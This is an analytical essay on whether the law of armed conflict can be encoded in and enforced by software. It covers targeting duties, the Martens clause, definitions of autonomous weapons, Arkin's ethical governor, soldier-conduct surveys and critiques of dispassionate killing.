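# Can the Law of War Be Written into Machines? Legal Codes, Technical Enforcement and Military Judgement

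## What does it mean to treat the law of war as code?

The law of armed conflict, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law, consists of the treaties and customs that govern conduct in war. It applies equally to all sides, whoever started the fighting, and it covers whom soldiers may attack, which weapons they may use and how they must treat people in their power. Commanders, soldiers and their legal advisers have always applied it. Some engineers, lawyers and philosophers now think that software could apply part of it too, by checking a proposed attack against the law and blocking it if it would break the law.

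### One attack and the duties that bear on it

Suppose an artillery officer is watching a drone feed at four in the afternoon. An enemy truck that has been firing rockets at her brigade has backed into the loading bay of a covered market, and its crew are reloading. Perhaps fifteen people are moving among the stalls, and two of them are carrying crates towards the truck. The market closes at six. The officer has a heavy guided shell ready now, and another unit could fire a smaller missile in forty minutes.

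Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The main text is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), or Additional Protocol I. Under its Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. The launcher easily meets both conditions. A market normally serves civilians, so an attacker who doubts whether it is contributing to the enemy's military action must presume that it is not. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt must likewise be presumed to be a civilian. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so their protection may depend on whether the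 crates hold rockets or onions. The officer may attack the crew, who are combatants, unless they surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves.

Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule can therefore permit an attack that kills civilians or prohibit one on a legitimate military target. The officer has to forecast both the harm and the advantage by estimating how many of the fifteen the shell would kill and how much destroying one launcher would help her brigade this afternoon. The treaty gives no common unit for the two and no ratio between them.

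Precautions are the feasible steps, listed in Article 57, that an attacker must take before and during an attack to spare civilians. The officer must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is wrong or the harm would be excessive. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, she must pick the one that endangers civilians least. In this case, a warning would empty the market but also send the truck away. Waiting until six would spare the shoppers but give the launcher two more hours to fire. Using the smaller missile changes the expected harm and therefore the proportionality estimate, so the officer cannot work through the duties one at a time.

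### Where the rules come from, and what they leave open

In 1863, during the American Civil War, the jurist Francis Lieber compiled instructions for the armies of the United States in the field, the first set of domestic rules of its kind. The first Geneva Convention followed a year later. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 regulated fighting on land, and the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protected the wounded, the shipwrecked, prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands. The duty to take precautions rested only on custom and broad readings of the Hague and Geneva treaties until the diplomatic conference of 1974 to 1977 drew up a written list, as Quéguiner recounts in the *International Review of the Red Cross*.

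Not every military power has ratified Protocol I. Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* counts 175 states that had done so by June 2025, but the United States signed without ratifying and Israel never signed. States outside the treaty must still follow any of its rules that are also custom, meaning general practice that states accept as law. A programmer writing "the law" into a machine therefore has to ask which state's obligations to encode.

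Kolb and Del Mar (2014), in *Treaties for Armed Conflict*, explain why so much of the law of war is written down by pointing to the people who have to use it. Soldiers mostly have no legal training, and in battle they have no time to weigh general principles against each other, so they need concrete rules they can apply quickly. Kolb and Del Mar cite the sixteenth-century jurist Alberico Gentili, who held that "a soldier ought to know arms and not the law". This reasoning could support legal software, but proposals for such software focus on the planning of attacks, where Kolb and Del Mar make an exception and expect senior officials to weigh the principles themselves.

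The drafters of the treaties acknowledged that their rules were incomplete. The Martens clause, named after the Russian jurist Friedrich Martens, first appeared in the preamble to a Hague Convention of 1899. It provided that "until a more complete code of the laws of war is issued", people in cases the treaty did not cover would remain under the protection of custom, the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience. *The Modern Relevance of the Martens Clause* traces the clause through several later treaties and raises the doubt that it was only a stop-gap, made redundant by fuller treaties. The wording of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, suggests otherwise, because its drafters put the clause into Article 1 and dropped the "until", even though the protocol contained far fuller rules on attack than its predecessors.

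Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause adds. Ticehurst (1997), in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, found no accepted interpretation. On the narrowest reading, it reminds states that custom still applies alongside a treaty. On a wider reading, which Ticehurst also describes, an act is not lawful merely because no treaty prohibits it. Anyone designing a legal check for a weapon has to choose between these readings, perhaps without noticing. A program that allows any attack not on its list of prohibitions assumes that whatever is not prohibited is lawful, which the wider reading rejects.

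### Orders, weapons and advice

Soldiers work mainly from rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when and how it may use weapons, and seldom directly from the treaties. These rules may be stricter than the law, for political or practical reasons, but they cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. The artillery officer's orders might require a general's approval before she fires on any building with civilians inside, even where the law would leave the choice to her. A programmer might be tempted to start with rules of engagement because staff officers have already turned broad duties into conditions, distances and levels of approval. However, software that enforces these rules enforces one army's policy, which may differ from the law at many points.

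The software could run in two different places. One is an autonomous weapon, which is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition, and Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find versions of it among other states, campaign groups and scholars. The definition is very broad. Because it does not require artificial intelligence, it covers landmines and types of missile interceptor that armed forces have fielded for decades.

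Some definitions of autonomous weapons are more demanding. British doctrine of 2017, since superseded, reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent, which allowed the Ministry of Defence to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that the weapon must be an artificial agent able to change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood object that such definitions can settle the legal argument in advance. If a weapon had to rewrite its own behaviour in the field to count as autonomous, no state could test it adequately beforehand, and every autonomous weapon would be unlawful by definition. The objection slightly overstates the problem with Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, which allows a weapon to alter its own rules but does not require it to, though it is a sound warning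 about definitions in general.

Diplomats have lately settled on something close to the broad version. A group of government experts has debated autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Its *Rolling Text* (2025) described an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person has set the parameters of the target. At the final session in 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a system also fits the description if a person names a class of targets and the system picks which object in that class to strike. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, records that the group adopted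 its report on 4 September. In November the treaty's members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to decide on. In the market case, it might put the launcher at the top of a list, estimate the deaths from each available weapon and suggest waiting until six, but the officer would still choose. With an autonomous weapon, she would choose earlier. She might launch a munition that circles the district for two hours, searching for anything that matches a stored profile of a rocket truck. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, stress that the people who configure and launch such a weapon will not necessarily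 know the exact target, place or time of the strike. When the officer launches, the truck may not yet have reached the market, so she has to judge proportionality before the circumstances of the strike exist.

### From written law to working software

People who speak of a "code" of war can mean two things. Codification is writing law down as an ordered set of rules. Lieber did it for one army, and the conference of 1974 to 1977 did it for any state that cared to join. The Red Cross did it for customary law in a study of 2005, which Articles of War's *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause* describes as a codification project. Encoding is expressing a rule in a form that a computer can apply. A text can be a model of codification and still be a long way from that. Article 57 has numbered paragraphs and lettered sub-paragraphs, and inside them stand the words "feasible" and "excessive". (Lawyers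 would call these standards, which call for evaluation, as opposed to rules, which turn on stated facts.)

The presumption in favour of civilians shows how much a programmer may have to add to the law's text. Image-recognition software might assign each figure on a drone feed a probability *p* of being a fighter. To apply the presumption, a programmer must pick a threshold *t* and have the machine treat the figure as a civilian whenever *p* < *t*. The Protocol doesn't specify *t*. If the probabilities are accurate, a threshold of 0.9 allows attacks on people who have as much as a one-in-ten chance of being civilians. A threshold of 0.99 cuts that to one in a hundred, but the weapon will also hold its fire against many more real fighters. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much uncertainty counts as doubt, a judgement the treaty's drafters left to the attacker.

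An encoder can also copy a text faithfully and get the law wrong. The Third Geneva Convention orders the release and repatriation of prisoners of war without delay once active hostilities end. Kolb and Del Mar explain that practice has changed since the Korean War, and that states may no longer send a prisoner home against his express wish. An arbitral tribunal implicitly accepted this in 2003. The Convention's wording on repatriation has not changed since 1949, so a machine that applied it literally would send some prisoners home against their wishes.

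Software can encode a rule without enforcing it. A driver can ignore a speed limit sign, or break the limit for a good reason and explain himself afterwards, but a limiter on the engine removes that choice. The duties in Article 57 are like the sign's, since they fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can disobey them. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a software component that checks a proposed lethal action against encoded constraints and blocks it if it fails, is meant to work like the limiter. Plenty of software falls between the two. A targeting screen that warns of a nearby school has encoded a rule, but an officer who can dismiss the warning can still break it. A limiter's weakness is that it still applies when its designers failed to foresee the case or its sensors are wrong.

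The comparison with code raises a legal dispute about what the law of armed conflict requires. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish two ways in which states and experts may understand that law. It may regulate only effects, in which case an army can use any mixture of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. Or it may also require people to make certain evaluations. On the second view, the owners of a machine that struck only lawful targets would still be breaking the law if no person had made those evaluations. The researchers conclude that existing law gives no general answer on how much human involvement it requires, and better engineering cannot settle the question.

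### Legalism, and four claims that travel together

The hope for legal software often reflects an older attitude towards rules, which the political theorist Judith Shklar described in *Legalism* (1964). Writing about lawyers and courts, she defined legalism as "the ethical attitude that holds moral conduct to be a matter ...", with moral relationships made up of duties and rights that rules determine. Hall (2025), in *Ideological Self-Consciousness*, explains her complaint that legalists assume the rules are already "there" for an impartial judge to apply, and reflect too little on when following rules is desirable. Shklar's main example was the Nuremberg trial. She thought that no established international rules existed under which to condemn Germany's leaders, so the trial was unjust by strict legality. She defended it anyway for what it would teach the people who were going to write West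 Germany's constitution.

*Judith Shklar versus the International Criminal Court* (2014) presents Shklar's central project as an attempt to save legalism for liberal politics, and Hall quotes her praise of it as a "civilized political ideology". So "legalism" need not be an insult. Someone can have good reasons to think that rule-following is most of what we should ask of frightened people with weapons.

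Technical legalism is the view that encoding legal rules in machines, and improving the code, can secure right conduct in war. Hardly anyone applies the term to their own view. The position appears under other names, such as machine ethics, ethical governors or compliance by design, and many who work under those names hold only part of it. It combines four claims: that the law can be encoded, that code can enforce it, that engineers can perfect the code, and that obeying the law is enough for acting well. People who argue about military software often defend one of these claims and think they have defended another.

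An engineer may be sure that she can encode the legal protection of marked hospitals, including its exceptions, but still deny that her code can enforce it. Smoke can hide the emblem, jamming can corrupt the weapon's position data, and a commander in a hurry may have the authority to switch the check off.

An air force planner might be happier about enforcement. He has a list of protected sites, and his missiles will not arm within a set distance of any of them. He trusts the lock, but he does not believe that successive versions will approach perfection, because the list starts to go out of date the day he loads it, and an enemy who learns of it will park launchers beside the sites. He sees a further obstacle for proportionality, since engineers would need an agreed set of right answers to test against before they could show that one version is better than the last.

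Suppose engineers one day build a weapon that never breaks the law, and it finds a rocket truck in an empty field, its crew eating supper, an hour before a ceasefire that both sides intend to keep. The crew are combatants who have not surrendered, and no civilian is near, so the rules on distinction and proportionality do not prohibit killing them. Someone could accept that the weapon's code is perfect and still think it would be wrong to fire, because obeying the law is not sufficient. This is the simplest form of the moral objection to legalism. The text that the UN experts adopted leaves little room for this objection. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version lost its reference to ethical considerations and narrowed its scope from all international law to the law of armed conflict. These changes are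 weak evidence of what governments believe about morality, since Russia and the United States, among others, had insisted on changes to provisions with wide support.

One can also accept only the claim about sufficiency. A traditional military lawyer may believe that a soldier who keeps the law of armed conflict has done all that anyone can ask, and also that no machine will ever apply the word "excessive". She would give the officer watching the drone feed a better legal adviser and would not change the software.

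## Why might a machine keep the law of war better than a soldier?

The military lawyer who would leave the software alone trusts the officer to keep the law. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, thinks soldiers as a group have not earned that trust. He argues that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people, even after training, to obey the law of armed conflict amid the horror of battle, and that armed robots could eventually do better. He hopes nobody will ever need such robots, but he expects wars to continue and armies to use robots in them.

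### Arkin's argument

Arkin starts with the reasons soldiers commit war crimes. His list, which draws on military lawyers and historians, includes heavy losses that make a unit want revenge, frustration, youth, poor training, an enemy who is hard to identify, and dehumanising names for the enemy. Fear also plays a part, because a soldier who waits to be sure that a figure in a doorway is armed may die before he finds out. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. A commander can also sacrifice it without the qualms he would feel about a person.

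The argument from self-preservation is the most persuasive part of the case. If waiting risks a machine and not a soldier's life, an army can demand 99 per cent confidence that someone is a fighter where it might otherwise have settled for 90. But the benefit comes from moving the soldier out of danger, and a drone operator in Nevada has no more need to shoot first than a robot does. Arkin acknowledges that armies have misused remotely operated weapons even with a person in direct control, and he worries that distance encourages "numbed killing". His argument from self-preservation therefore supports unmanned weapons in general, and only his other arguments favour autonomous ones. It also weakens when a robot is guarding a platoon, since its programmers must then decide how much danger to the platoon they will accept to make the robot more cautious.

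Arkin also expects machines to avoid the errors that stress causes in human thinking. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Arkin attributes the mistake partly to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe and ignore whatever contradicts it. He thinks engineers need not build this habit into a robot, and that a robot with better sensors could combine reports from many sources faster than any person.

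Mistakes of this kind may matter more than rage. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by the scholars Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, opposes autonomous weapons, but it cites a finding by the analyst Larry Lewis that helps Arkin's case. Lewis found that close to half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification. A calm soldier can misidentify a target as easily as an angry one, so removing anger would not have prevented most of those casualties, though better recognition might have. Yet Arkin himself lists recognition, especially telling combatants from noncombatants, among the "daunting problems". He also lists turning treaties into a form machines can use, guaranteeing that a robot's behaviour stays within its limits, and settling who is responsible for what it does.

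Another suggested benefit is that robots working alongside soldiers could watch everyone's conduct and report abuses, and that their presence alone might deter some. This is plausible, but the robots wouldn't need weapons for this, and an army could get an impartial record from cameras instead.

Arkin compares robots with soldiers in similar circumstances, not with a standard of perfection, and he would count any reduction in civilian deaths as a humanitarian achievement. This comparison is reasonable, since civilians gain nothing if an army rejects a safer weapon for being imperfect. But leaving out fear and anger reduces violations only if the machine adds fewer errors than it removes. Arkin gives good reasons to think that a robot would not fail in the ways soldiers do, but much less reason to think that it would fail less often.

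### The survey from Iraq

Arkin relies heavily on a survey of American troops to show how low the human standard is. The Army's Mental Health Advisory Team (2006) collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the commanding general in Iraq had requested the study, chiefly to assess the troops' mental health and the care available to them. *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics* adds that the commander, General Casey, also wanted to assess his force's ethical culture, so the team asked about ethics for the first time.

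About one in ten of the troops admitted unnecessarily hitting or kicking a noncombatant or damaging Iraqi property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of each group thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life or to get important information about insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Although they had received ethics training, 28 per cent of soldiers and 31 per cent of Marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond.

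The results are also consistent with Arkin's view that revenge is a cause of misconduct. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, and troops who had lost a member of their team reported more violations. These are correlations, however, and the same events may have caused both the anger and the misconduct.

The survey's findings are weaker evidence for his conclusion about weapons. The questions about the troops' own conduct covered insults, blows and damage to property, but not how often anyone had attacked a civilian or fired when the expected harm was excessive. Checking a missile's target would not stop a soldier from kicking a man during a house search. The survey question closest to the use of weapons was about rules of engagement, which just under 10 per cent of the troops said their unit modified to accomplish the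 mission.

The survey also mixed what troops thought with what they did. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official stressed that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them by mistreating noncombatants, and credited their leaders and training. That is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who admitted to mistreatment or needless damage. Still, if leaders and training can affect how soldiers behave, the standard a machine has to meet is not fixed.

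### Soldiers can improve too

A later study of one American brigade suggests that soldiers' conduct, the standard a machine would have to beat, can improve quickly. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2011) assessed a 60-to-90-minute course that commanders in Iraq ran between December 2007 and January 2008. Officers showed their subordinates short clips from war films, such as the village search in *Platoon*, and discussed with them what the soldiers on screen should have done. The subordinates then taught the people below them, until the whole brigade of about 3,500 had taken the course.

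The researchers compared anonymous answers from 397 soldiers surveyed early in the deployment with answers from 421 surveyed three to four months after the course. They also reported figures for the soldiers in the 2006 survey.

| Share of soldiers who... | 2006 survey | Brigade before course | Brigade after course |
|---|---|---|---|
| insulted or cursed noncombatants | 37% | 30% | 21% |
| damaged property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% | 5% |
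| hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant | 36% | 36% | 59% |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 44% | 42% | 64% |

(The 44 per cent in the last row does not match Arkin's version of the same survey, which implies that 55 per cent of soldiers would report such a killing. Neither paper explains the difference.)

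The falls in hitting and kicking and in reports that a unit had modified or ignored its rules of engagement were small enough to be due to chance. The other changes in the table were statistically significant. The share of soldiers who had faced an ethical situation without knowing how to respond also fell, from 30 to 11 per cent. Confusion is one of the failings that Arkin hopes machines will avoid, but an hour or so of discussion seems to have removed much of the soldiers' confusion.

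The study has limits. Warner and colleagues did not randomly assign soldiers to take or skip the course, and because the answers were anonymous, they could not track individuals between surveys. Soldiers who have just heard their commander condemn looting may also be less willing to admit to it. The researchers reply that the second survey came months after the course, and that misconduct in the wider force grew with time in Iraq, so the brigade's answers should have got worse. These are fair replies, but the soldiers may still have mainly learned which answers their leaders wanted.

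Some of the results support Arkin. Even after the course, about four in ten soldiers did not say they would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant. The strongest predictor of misconduct was how much combat a soldier had seen, which the researchers scored from 0 to 45. Each extra point raised the odds of mistreating noncombatants or their property by about 7 per cent, so ten extra points would roughly double the odds. The estimate is rough because only 28 soldiers in the second sample admitted to such mistreatment. Post-traumatic stress disorder, which many people blame for such behaviour, made no difference to mistreatment once the researchers allowed for combat. A robot would not become more brutal after more ambushes unless its designers let it learn from them.

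The International Committee of the Red Cross has twice studied why fighters keep or break the law. *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004), by Daniel Muñoz-Rojas and Jean-Jacques Frésard, found that knowing and accepting the rules was not enough. Fighters conformed to their group, obeyed their superiors and justified breaking rules they endorsed. The study recommended clear orders, training and effective sanctions over appeals to moral values. *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018) partly revised this advice. It still treated law as important for setting standards, but concluded that restraint lasts longer when fighters make the values behind the law part of their identity.

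The 2004 study gives some support to machine enforcement. If soldiers break rules they know and accept, teaching them the rules again will not be enough, and a lock on the weapon might help. But both studies trace much misconduct to groups and chains of command, and a robot also has a commander. A lock also would not replace the belief, identified in the 2018 study, that "people like me do not abuse prisoners". That belief may restrain a soldier in a situation that no rule covers, where a lock would have no rule to enforce.

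### MacIntosh: automation as the fulfilment of the rule of law

Arkin's case rests on how badly soldiers behave, so better training could weaken it. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh relies less on such evidence in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016). He argues that the rule of law is meant to have people live by principles impartially, to everyone's benefit, but the people who administer it are inevitably partial. They also tire, lack willpower and fail to work out everything their principles imply. In his view, engineers could build machines without these faults. He concludes that anyone who values the rule of law should want to automate it as far as possible, including how societies make laws as well as how they enforce them.

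He thinks that legal institutions already resemble machines in some respects. Legislators make the law, judges interpret it and police officers enforce it. An officer may campaign against a statute she thinks is foolish, but she may not rewrite it. Because institutions divide the work this way, a robot would only have to do one job at least as well as the fallible person who does it now, without mastering the whole of law or morality.

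MacIntosh argues that although fallible people will write the programs, they can work at leisure while colleagues, overseers and interest groups check the code for bias. The machine can then apply their considered judgement under pressure. In his example, a foreign power is considering arming one side in a civil war but fears that side will use the weapons for revenge after years of religious conflict. Sending autonomous weapons that the foreign power has programmed itself might spare lives and interrupt the cycle of revenge.

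Programmers who work far from the fighting escape its pressures, but they also lack information about it. Someone who writes a rule in March cannot know whether the market will be open in June or what will be in the crates. For some laws this hardly matters. MacIntosh points out that computers already check most people's tax forms without a human reviewer, and the relevant facts are already in boxes on the form when the check begins. He adds that it is easy to program a machine to find errors in a tax payment and hard to get one to recognise a signature on a cheque. Machines have become much better at recognition since 2016. But the duty of distinction depends on recognising people and objects that an enemy may be trying to disguise, so applying it is more like recognising a signature than checking a tax form.

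MacIntosh accepts that his argument may depend on what law is. On what he calls the "rote" conception, law consists of unambiguous rules that officials apply literally and without exception. On the "deliberation" conception, people argue over ambiguous rules and over whether the rules fit the case at all. Rote law is easier to automate, although he thinks machines could handle some matters, such as parking offences, even on the deliberation conception. On either conception, he says, knowing what law is includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, so a machine that fully took over a person's role might have to decide whether to comply. An army that buys a legal lock for its weapons presumably does not want the lock to make that decision. Such a lock does less than the administration of law MacIntosh describes, and his argument from the rule of law supports it only where the rules are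 clear and obeying them is right.

### Killing without passion

MacIntosh and Arkin both want to remove human weakness from the moment of decision. Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst killing in history did not result from anyone losing control. In the Second Boer War, British forces under Herbert Kitchener swept the country in systematic drives, organised like a sporting shoot, and measured their success by the weekly "bag" of people killed, wounded and captured. They also cleared civilians off the land. In the Nazi camps, the SS sorted prisoners into categories by coloured triangles on their clothes, and uncontrolled brutality gave way to cold, methodical destruction.

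Renic and Schwarz's example from Vietnam is closer to modern targeting. Robert McNamara, who came to the Pentagon from the Ford Motor Company, tried to manage the war through numbers. His department assumed that enough enemy deaths would bring victory, so it counted bodies. This rewarded units for killing and gave them a reason to classify the dead as enemies, and American troops came to treat anyone in loose black clothes or a conical hat as a potential fighter. Renic and Schwarz argue that the American drone programme widened its targets in a similar way. It began with confirmed terrorists at the highest level and became less selective as the killing became routine. Barack Obama later said that the machinery had started "becoming too easy" and that he had imposed reforms.

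Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen three conditions that the psychologist Herbert Kelman identified as weakening people's inhibitions against violence. Authorisation lets people hand responsibility to someone above them, and operators of autonomous weapons tend to defer to a computer they do not fully understand. Routinisation breaks the killing into small technical tasks, so people have fewer occasions to ask whether it is right. With autonomous weapons, many people each handle a small part of the process. Dehumanisation makes the victims seem to fall outside morality, and autonomous weapons present the target as a pattern in data. Renic and Schwarz's claim is about process, and they do not claim that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

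Arkin's own sources suggest that some war crimes originate with commanders or governments. His list of causes includes pressure to produce a high body count and unclear orders. He also cites the scholar Hugo Slim's list of reasons for killing civilians, several of which could be deliberate policies, such as terrorising a population into compliance or killing people who might fight later. Arkin responds that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence and likely to remain so. That may be true of the robot, but a government that wants to punish a village could still use a robot that follows its orders.

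Defenders of autonomous weapons such as Deane Baker and the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, whose views Renic and Schwarz summarise, argue that the weapon is a tool carrying out rules that people have given it. On this view, the people who demanded the body count are to blame for it. People could also give the weapon good rules. A weapon whose rules really prevented it from attacking civilians would have been useless for Kitchener's clearances or for a death camp. Renic and Schwarz also report the complaint that opponents of the weapons compare the machine with an ideally reflective and compassionate soldier rather than with the confused and distressed people who usually do the fighting.

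Whether this answer works depends on who can change the rules. If a legal lock binds the soldier but his government can rewrite it, the lock guards against massacres started by enraged soldiers but not against those ordered as policy. It may even make massacres ordered as policy easier, because a government that relies on soldiers needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Arkin cites a study from the Second World War in which only 15 per cent of 400 soldiers had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since doubted those figures. Arkin uses them to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters, but if the figures are even partly right, automation would remove a restraint, the reluctance of soldiers to kill.

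The history does not prove that this restraint is strong. People carried out every atrocity that Renic and Schwarz describe, and enough of them cooperated for the killing to go on. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that humans are not a reliable safeguard, but object that a machine cannot even recognise when it should stop. That objection raises the separate question of whether following rules can amount to moral judgement. Their cases are also relevant to the narrower question of whether a machine or a soldier would break the law less often, because they show that taking passion out of killing does not make it lawful. But they do not show how often soldiers have stopped an unlawful policy that a machine would have carried out.

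### What would show that a machine does better

To test Arkin's claim, an army would first have to know how often its soldiers make unlawful attacks. Neither the Iraq survey nor Lewis's finding provides that rate. The survey measured how many troops admitted to mistreating people or property, and Lewis's finding concerns the causes of civilian casualties. To calculate the rate, the army would also have to count the occasions when soldiers could have attacked, including those when they rightly held their fire.

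The soldiers in the comparison should also have the machine's advantages. If a robot with excellent sensors outperforms a frightened nineteen-year-old at a checkpoint, the sensors may explain the result. A fairer test would give the same sensor feed to a well-trained operator in a safe place, perhaps one who had taken a course like the brigade's in Iraq. Independent lawyers would judge each decision without knowing whether a person or a machine had made it. They would have to record lawful attacks that the machine refused as well as unlawful ones that it made, because a machine could avoid unlawful attacks simply by never firing. The lawyers may disagree about whether some attacks were proportionate.

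Testers would also need about 3,000 independent trials without a violation to claim with 95 per cent confidence that a machine attacks unlawfully less than once in a thousand decisions. The trials would have to resemble the war in which the army means to use the weapon, and an enemy who studied the weapon would try to make the war differ from them. Errors may also come in clusters. Soldiers make different mistakes, but if a thousand robots run the same software and it misidentifies a certain kind of ambulance as a troop carrier, all of them may make that mistake on the same day.

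Even a reliable error rate would not show how many civilians would be harmed, because machines may change how often an army attacks. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks, 5 of them unlawful. If robots make attacking so cheap and safe that the same army carries out 300 attacks, 3 per cent of them unlawful, the share of unlawful attacks falls but their number rises from 5 to 9.

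## How would a machine check an attack against the law?

Arkin began work in 2006 on software to make a robot obey the law. According to Communications of the ACM, the US Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years to survey soldiers, roboticists and policymakers, design a system, and build and test a proof of concept. The magazine also reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Department of Defense intended to use the result. In his 2007 report, as quoted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008), Arkin called his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". But he and his colleagues published their algorithms, so we can follow one strike from the sensors to the weapon and see where the software checks it against the law.

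### The actions that remain

A robot's controller turns what its sensors detect into a proposed response. Arkin divides the lethal responses the robot could make into an ethical set and an unethical set. The ethical governor must stop any response in the unethical set from reaching the weapons. If the controller proposes one, the governor replaces it with the "null response", and the robot does not fire.

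A response in this sense includes details such as where a weapon is released. Dropping a bomb on a convoy from one point and dropping the same bomb from further south are different responses, so the governor may permit one and block the other.

Nobody could list every unethical response in advance, so programmers write constraints, and any response the constraints don't rule out is permitted. In the prototype that Arkin's laboratory built in 2009, each constraint is a short record with a label marking it as a prohibition or an obligation, its origin in the laws of war or the rules of engagement, a switch that turns it on or off, descriptions for human readers, and a logical formula. The prototype stores constraints from the laws of war in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without special "two-key" permission, and the current mission's rules of engagement in a short-term memory.

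The description in one of these records, in words close to a treaty's, forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. But the record's formula applies when the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark. It therefore also protects an enemy platoon standing next to the building, and someone has to decide what distance counts as near. Here the programmers made the rule stricter than the text, but they could as easily have made it looser, and the governor would have enforced that version just as reliably.

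The governor enforces whatever constraints it is given. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) describe the need to make robots adhere to "moral standards, however defined", and they see the same need in elder care and robot nannies. At best, the governor guarantees that every response satisfies its constraints. The permitted responses match the law only if the programmers wrote the constraints correctly and the robot's information is accurate.

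### Must, must not and may

Deontic logic deals with what people must, may and must not do. It usually defines permission and prohibition in terms of obligation. If O(*a*) means that one must do *a*, then *a* is forbidden when O(not-*a*) is true and permitted when O(not-*a*) is false. On these definitions, one may do anything that is not forbidden.

Arkin and his colleagues want a stricter rule for killing. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that a lethal action by an unmanned system must be obligatory and not merely permissible. In their scheme the laws of war supply only prohibitions. The rules of engagement can supply further prohibitions, and they also supply the obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". If *f*₁ to *f*ₘ are the conditions of the active prohibitions and *o*₁ to *o*ₙ those of the active obligations, the governor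 lets an attack go forward only if

(not *f*₁ and not *f*₂ … and not *f*ₘ) and (*o*₁ or *o*₂ … or *o*ₙ).

The robot can fire only if no prohibition is true and at least one obligation is true. If a commander loads no obligations, the robot cannot use lethal force at all.

This default partly follows the wider reading of the Martens Clause, because an attack needs more than the absence of a prohibition. But once the order to engage convoys is active, the governor permits any attack on a convoy that no listed prohibition covers, provided the damage estimate is acceptable.

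Arkin and colleagues chose this rule mainly to make responsibility clear, since every lethal action then traces back to an order that a person has written down and accepted. The drawback is that the governor cannot choose to spare a lawful target when an obligation is true and no prohibition applies, though a commander could leave the obligation out. The law of armed conflict rarely requires a soldier to kill a lawful target, so a soldier who finds the rocket crew eating supper before a ceasefire can leave them alone.

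The 2009 prototype uses less deontic logic than this account suggests. Its formulas are in propositional logic, which handles only "and", "or" and "not". The software represents "must" and "must not" through the label on each record and the order in which it evaluates the records.

### One strike, from sensor to weapon

The prototype ran in MissionLab, the laboratory's simulator for robot missions. A simulated drone flew a fixed route with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. Its orders allowed it to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two "kill zones". The first zone contained a cemetery, and the second contained a hospital and an apartment building. The researchers made the controller propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

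In the design, the drone's perception software gives each object a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a degree of certainty. The governor compares the certainty with a threshold that someone chose before the mission, the number *t* that the treaty does not set. If the certainty is too low, the drone may not attack, though it could manoeuvre for a better look. An evidence generator then combines the identification with the map and the mission orders, and posts a list of plain assertions for the rest of the governor.

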